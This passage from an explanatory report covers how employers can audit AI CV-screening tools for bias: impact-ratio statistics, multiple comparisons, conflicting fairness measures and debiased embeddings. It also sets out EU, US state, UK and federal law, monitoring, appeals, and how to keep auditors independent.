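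Under the current guidelines, the agencies may infer that an employer's selection process has an adverse impact if the employer hasn't kept the required data and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest.

Some auditors might guess race or sex from applicants' names, which New York doesn't allow. Wrong guesses tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply, and a tool selects 8% of the Black applicants and 12% of the White ones, for a ratio of 0.67. Suppose also that the software used to guess race is right for three-quarters of each group. The people it labels White are 75% White and 25% Black, so their selection rate is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 8% = 11%. The rate for those it labels Black is 9%. The ratio between these rates is 0.82, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule only because of the labelling errors.

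That calculation assumes the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool marks down distinctively Black names, and the software recognises Black applicants mainly by those names, the estimated gap could be too large instead. Self-reported data are better, though applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. The auditor should state how many did not answer and recalculate the ratio under different assumptions about them. Matched CVs avoid the problem because the auditor decides which group each version signals.

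### Thirty comparisons at once

If a tool treats everyone alike, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues ran their race test on 14 language models, so each result needed a p-value below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. The p-values for Grok-4.1-fast (0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (0.041) were above that threshold, so neither result was significant after the correction.

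Impact ratios have a similar problem even without p-values, because each ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool gives every applicant in ten groups of 100 a 10% chance of passing. By luck, the most successful group will typically have about 15 passes and the least successful five or six. The lowest ratio will then be about 0.4, even though every group had the same chance.

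A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real discrimination harder to detect, especially in small groups. It's probably best to choose two or three main comparisons in advance and treat the others as exploratory. If an exploratory comparison shows a low ratio for Asian men, for example, the auditor can test that result on next year's applicants or with matched CVs before drawing a conclusion.

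### Writing the plan before seeing the data

If an auditor can choose the cut-off, the period, the groups and the treatment of missing data after seeing the results, they can usually find a combination that passes. This can happen without dishonesty. A vendor may sincerely believe that a quarter with bad results was unrepresentative, but it is less likely to look for reasons to exclude a quarter with good ones.

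The auditor should therefore write and date a plan before anyone calculates a result. The merchant's plan might specify women's impact ratio in the top ten of each vacancy, averaged across last year's 40 vacancies, with an interval. It might also include age as the second main comparison and set out how to treat applicants who didn't give their age. The plan should include the smallest gap that would concern the merchant and whether there are enough data to detect it. The auditor can still investigate surprises, but should identify any analysis added later.

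### When fairness measures disagree

If the groups differ in how many applicants are suitable, a tool generally can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and a trustworthy work sample shows that 300 of the women and 200 of the men are suitable. The tool is equally accurate for both sexes:

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants who pass | 240 of 300 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
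| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 70 of 700 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 31% | 24% |
| Share of those who pass who are suitable | 77% | 67% |

The true positive rate gap is zero, but men's impact ratio is 24/31 = 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. Even a tool that passed all the suitable people and no one else would have a ratio of 200/300 = 0.67.

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If t is the share of suitable people who pass, f the share of unsuitable people who pass, and s the share of a group that is suitable, then

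selection rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

If the tool selects the same share of suitable people (t) and the same share of unsuitable people (f) in both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in the share who are suitable (s), here 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The rates are equal only if the groups are equally suitable or if t equals f, which would mean the tool can't tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. The employer could equalise the rates by dropping 35 women and adding 35 men, but a suitable woman would then probably have a worse chance of being selected than a suitable man.

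Psychologists who study hiring tests use a different standard of fairness from the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and colleagues report that the American Psychological Association, in its principles for such tests, explicitly rejects the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. Its concern is predictive bias, which means systematically predicting too high or too low a result for one group. The tool in the table also does poorly on that standard, since a pass is a better sign of suitability in a woman than in a man.

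For CV screening, the true positive rate gap seems the best main measure when the employer has good evidence of suitability. A suitable person who fails the screen usually has no second chance, while an unsuitable person who passes takes up an interview. If the only evidence is past hiring decisions, the measure would reflect any prejudice in them, so the impact ratio is safer.

The auditor should also question any measured difference in suitability. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that employment tests often disadvantage minority candidates who would do the job about as well as White candidates. If the work sample underrated men, the two groups might be equally suitable, and the low impact ratio would be the more accurate warning.

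When the measures conflict, the guidelines recommend using the procedure with less adverse impact, provided the procedures are about equally valid. This supports the earlier choice of redaction for the merchant. Redaction found as many suitable people as the original embedding and selected women and men more equally, whereas debiasing found too few suitable people to count as equally valid.

The reason for the choice can matter legally in the US. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had outperformed others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. So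 a US employer would probably find it easier to defend a change that corrects a measured failure to recognise suitable candidates than one chosen only to raise an impact ratio.

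## Who should carry out the audit, and what should follow from it?

The employer should be responsible for the audit because it makes the hiring decisions and holds the applicants' records. But it can't run every test alone. The embedding's supplier knows what it tried to remove but has no data on the employer's applicants, and the tool's vendor controls most of what happens between the embedding and the ranked list. Current laws mostly require companies to document their tools and inform applicants, and few require a test that would find bias left in a debiased embedding.

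### Dividing the work

| Company | What it can test | What it usually can't see | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding supplier | Probes before and after debiasing, and the loss of useful information | Job advertisements, cut-offs and hiring decisions | Which attributes it removed, by what definition and with what data, and every probe result, including the failures |
| Tool vendor | Rankings with and without debiasing, matched CVs, file formats | What recruiters do with the list, and whether rejected applicants were suitable | The supplier's results, any later training, the other parts of the score, version numbers and failed tests |
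| Employer | Selection rates at the real cut-off, applicants' suitability, recruiters' choices | The embedding and the code, unless the contract gives access | Audit results and applicants' complaints, so that the vendor can fix faults |

A useful statement from the supplier to the builders' merchant might read: "We removed sex by linear erasure, using 300,000 English-language biographies. On new biographies, a linear probe predicted sex correctly 51% of the time, and the best of ten nonlinear probes did so 78% of the time. We did not test age, ethnicity or disability." "Debiased for gender" would leave out the 78%, which is the merchant's main reason to test its shortlists closely. The merchant would also want to know that the supplier used biographies, since its own applicants send CVs.

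The employer also needs to know how many versions a vendor tried, because one pass in 20 attempts may have been luck.

The employer should negotiate access before signing the contract, including the right to rank its own applicants with the original embedding. Outsiders rarely get such access.

### European rules from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider, usually the vendor, will have to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also design the tool so that people can understand its limits and overrule it. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the tool, and must monitor how it works.

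These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A tool already on the market by then will be exempt, at least for private employers, unless its design later changes significantly. Replacing an ordinary embedding with a debiased one might count as such a change, but the amendment leaves this unclear.

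The amendment also lets vendors and employers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and this permission already applies. In EU law, the sensitive categories include ethnicity and health, but not sex or age. A company must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also limit reuse, control access, keep other parties from accessing the data, record its reasons for using it and delete it afterwards. Employers are allowed but not required to do these checks.

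The ban on access by other parties complicates an outside audit, because an employer can't send data on applicants' ethnicity to the vendor or an independent auditor. The employer could instead run the auditor's code on its own computers and release only the totals, or use the secure calculation methods described earlier.

Vendors and their suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide, but this rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A supplier that releases a free, open-source debiased embedding might therefore not have to provide either.

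Vendors that comply may well find some residual bias, because they will have to look for it. But the duty concerns the data used to train and test the system, and vendors can largely choose how to check that data. A vendor could balance the numbers of women and men in its data and still miss a penalty for career gaps.

### Colorado, Illinois, California and the UK

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The bill replaces a 2024 law that never came into force. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops that law's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments.

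Under the new law, developers must tell employers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and important updates. A company that makes a component for such tools also counts as a developer, unless someone added the component to a tool without the company's knowledge. A supplier that markets debiased embeddings for hiring would therefore have to disclose their known limitations. But the law doesn't require anyone to test for limitations, so a supplier that has run only a linear probe could leave out a problem that a nonlinear probe would have revealed.

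Liability rules give companies more reason to audit. In a discrimination case, a court will divide the fault between the developer and the employer. A contract that makes one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination is generally void, so an employer can't rely on the developer's promise to pay.

Enforcement may be limited. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature's first-year budget for the law is $46,190, based on an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, although the law also covers lending, housing, insurance and health care.

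Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. The law does not require a bias test, though its zip code rule could affect the distance filters that some screening tools apply after the embedding step.

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, don't require an audit either, but having done one can help an employer defend a claim. If an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A vendor's old linear probe would probably be of little help. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume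 screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) adds that in 2024 California became the first state to recognise explicitly that discrimination can be based on a combination of characteristics. This gives employers in the state a legal reason to test combined groups.

In the UK, employers are liable for indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, and data protection law requires a risk assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. The government's recruitment guidance recommends bias audits but isn't binding. The data protection regulator has audited AI recruitment software and, according to Wilson and Caliskan, found several fairness and privacy problems and made nearly 300 recommendations. This suggests that a regulator with access can find a lot that a vendor doesn't mention on its website.

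| Place | Position in December 2026 | Would compliance reveal bias left after debiasing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 | Possibly, depending on the vendor's choice of tests |
| Colorado | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | Only if the developer already knows about it |
| Illinois | In force | No, because the law requires notice but no testing |
| California | In force | Only if the employer chooses to test |
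| UK | General equality and data protection law, with voluntary guidance | Possibly, if the risk assessment tests real decisions |
| US federal law | Disparate impact remains in the statute, but agencies are retreating from it | Probably only through a lawsuit |

### The US federal position

An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact as necessary for the business, but the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would make such cases harder for claimants. They would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and provide specific evidence of a better alternative. The employer would have to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that selection procedures are job-related. A tool that ranks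 CVs by their similarity to the job advertisement would probably meet that standard, even with an impact ratio of 0.6.

Courts don't have to agree with the DOJ's opinion because, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, it lacks the force of law. But the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

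Employers would still need to test after the planned withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines. Ogletree explains that withdrawal would leave the statute in place but remove the protection employers get from validating a procedure by the guidelines' standards. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that employers may also still need race and sex data under some state laws. Such data can help either side in a lawsuit.

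An audit that compares several versions of a ranking can give a claimant the evidence they need of a better alternative. If the merchant were American and its audit showed that it could find as many suitable people with less impact by using redaction, a claimant could use that result to challenge its decision to keep the original ranking. An employer that commissions such an audit should therefore be ready to act on the results.

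### When the remedy may be unlawful

Suppose a screening tool passes too few women. The employer could add three points to every woman's score or stop the tool from penalising career gaps. Both changes might raise women's selection rate by the same amount, but only the first treats applicants differently because of their sex. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests. A court would have to decide whether a CV ranking is such a test. Changing a finished shortlist so that half of it is female is also risky, because some men would lose their places because of their sex.

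Erasure is harder to classify. The LEACE formula applies the same calculation to every CV and doesn't require the applicant's sex as an input. But the developer used data on sex to build the formula, in order to make the average embeddings for men and women equal.

One legal view treats that aim as decisive. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument about neutral changes made to alter the racial balance could also apply to sex, because the Office cites a 2011 appeals court ruling that extended the reasoning in *Ricci* to sex. Isley and colleagues warned that erasing gender might count as unlawful balancing, but they also cite legal scholarship on the other side.

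The opposing view draws on another part of *Ricci*. The Supreme Court objected to New Haven discarding exam results after the firefighters had earned them, but it accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. On this view, choosing a debiased embedding before anybody applies is part of designing the test, and no applicant loses a place they had already won.

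Supporters of this view can also cite *Weber* and *Johnson*, two older Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary affirmative action. The EEOC voted in June to withdraw its guidance on such plans, but this doesn't reverse either decision, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026).

The argument about test design seems persuasive for ordinary debiasing, but much weaker for a method that the employer keeps adjusting until it selects equal shares. An employer that finds a problem takes less risk by changing the tool for future vacancies than by re-running a list because it dislikes the result.

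UK and EU law also restrict group preferences. In the UK, an employer may favour somebody from an under-represented group only when choosing between equally qualified candidates, and not as a routine policy. The EU's Court of Justice has rejected rules that give women automatic priority. Adding points to women's scores would therefore be hard to defend in either the UK or the EU.

### Limits set before the results arrive

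The employer should decide in advance which results would stop it from using the tool. None of the laws above sets such limits, so the merchant has to choose its own. It might refuse any version of the ranking that:

- gives the stronger CV the higher score in fewer than 90% of pairs that differ by one required qualification;
- has an impact ratio below 0.8 for women or men, with a statistically significant gap; or
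- finds fewer than 95% as many suitable people as the current ranking.

Suppose all the versions pass the first test. On the figures given earlier, the original embedding fails the second test, and the debiased embedding fails the third because it finds 184 suitable people instead of 232. Redaction passes both, but its gap between women and men has a z of 1.94, just below the threshold of 1.96. The merchant should therefore introduce it as a trial and keep checking the gap.

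The right response to a failure depends on its cause:

- If the tool can't tell a good CV from a bad one, the merchant shouldn't use it at all.
- If the problem appears only in French CVs, the merchant can keep the tool for its British branches.
- If career gaps cause the disparity, the vendor can remove them from the text or score applicants on chosen criteria instead, and the auditor can then repeat the tests on new applicants.

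The evidence for adding human review is weak, though it is the easiest response to promise. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people mostly followed biased recommendations even when they could read all the CVs. Wilson and Caliskan therefore argue that audit laws should cover tools that work alongside human decision-makers. Under a useful standard set by the Colorado General Assembly, reviewers must be trained, have the authority to overrule the tool, look at the original evidence and not default to the tool's output. An employer could go further and hide the scores until the reviewer has made a decision.

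A small employer should also consider doing without the ranking. At five minutes each, reading all 4,000 of the merchant's CVs would take about 330 hours a year, which may cost less than a thorough audit. The merchant would still need to check its recruiters for bias.

### Monitoring after release

Selection rates are a slow way to detect a new problem. For the merchant to detect a gap reliably from three months of applications, it would have to be about twice as large as with a full year's. With an average selection rate of 10%, that means a gap of more than 5 percentage points. Testing more often also causes more false alarms. If the tool is fair, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

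A fixed set of test CVs can reveal some changes much sooner. The merchant could score 200 matched CVs against one advertisement, save the results, and score the same CVs again every week. The scores should stay almost exactly the same. If they move, the vendor has probably changed something, and the merchant can repeat the relevant parts of the audit. This test won't detect a change in who applies, so the merchant still needs to compare selection rates every year.

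The contract should require the vendor to announce updates before they take effect. Colorado's law will require notice of important updates, but only "within a reasonable time". The merchant should also decide who can switch the tool off and how to screen applicants while it is off. Otherwise, a recruiter with 100 unread CVs will have a strong reason to keep using it.

There is little public evidence on how well monitoring works for hiring tools. New York's follow-up audits don't provide it, for the reasons given earlier.

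### Notice and appeal

Colorado law gives rejected applicants more information than most laws do. Employers must announce beforehand that they use a screening tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to ask for its name, version and developer, and the types of data it used. Applicants can correct inaccurate personal data and request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but they can't demand correction of a score. In the UK and the EU, data protection law also lets people contest significant decisions that software makes alone.

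Appeals can correct individual mistakes, such as when the software has lost half of a scanned CV. They are much less likely to reveal bias in an embedding. An applicant who ranks 14th out of 100 can't see how the tool scored other people, or know that she would have come 9th under a man's name. If an explanation takes 30 days to arrive, the employer may also have filled the job by then.

Wilson and Caliskan suggest learning from the US rules on background checks. For more than 50 years, employers have had to tell applicants when a background report contributed to a rejection, and applicants can dispute errors in it. The comparison is limited because applicants can check the facts in a background report, such as a conviction or a debt, but a similarity score of 0.71 gives them nothing to dispute.

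The employer should therefore review some rejected applications without waiting for appeals. If 2% of the merchant's 3,600 rejected applicants asked for a review each year, that would be 72 people, and they might be unusually confident or well informed. Reviewing another 100 rejected applicants chosen at random would better show whom the tool overlooks.

### Who pays the auditor?

An employer's own staff know the jobs and can see the applicants' records, but they answer to managers who may have pushed for the tool, and they know a bad result could become evidence in court. An auditor paid by the vendor may get access to the code, as the auditors of pymetrics did, but the vendor can influence what the audit covers. An outside researcher has the least reason to please anyone but often has no access to the system.

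The EU's rules will rely mainly on vendors checking their own systems. A vendor of recruitment software can certify that its system meets the AI Act's requirements without an outside body. The EU lists the types of system that such bodies can be approved to assess, and the only high-risk uses on that list outside regulated products are biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

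The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors assigned at random. The second group received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

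Independence may make less difference to hiring audits than to pollution audits, because it is harder for an inspector to recreate a year of applications than to measure smoke again. Still, some clients in New York paid for audits and then declined to publish them, which suggests that paying for an audit gives a company some control over what the public learns.

A regulator or trade body could copy the Gujarat system by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second auditor repeat a sample of the work. Until one does, the merchant could have its staff run the tests according to a dated plan and pay an outside statistician a fixed fee to check the raw results. The contract should let the statistician publish the findings, including any limits the tool failed to meet.
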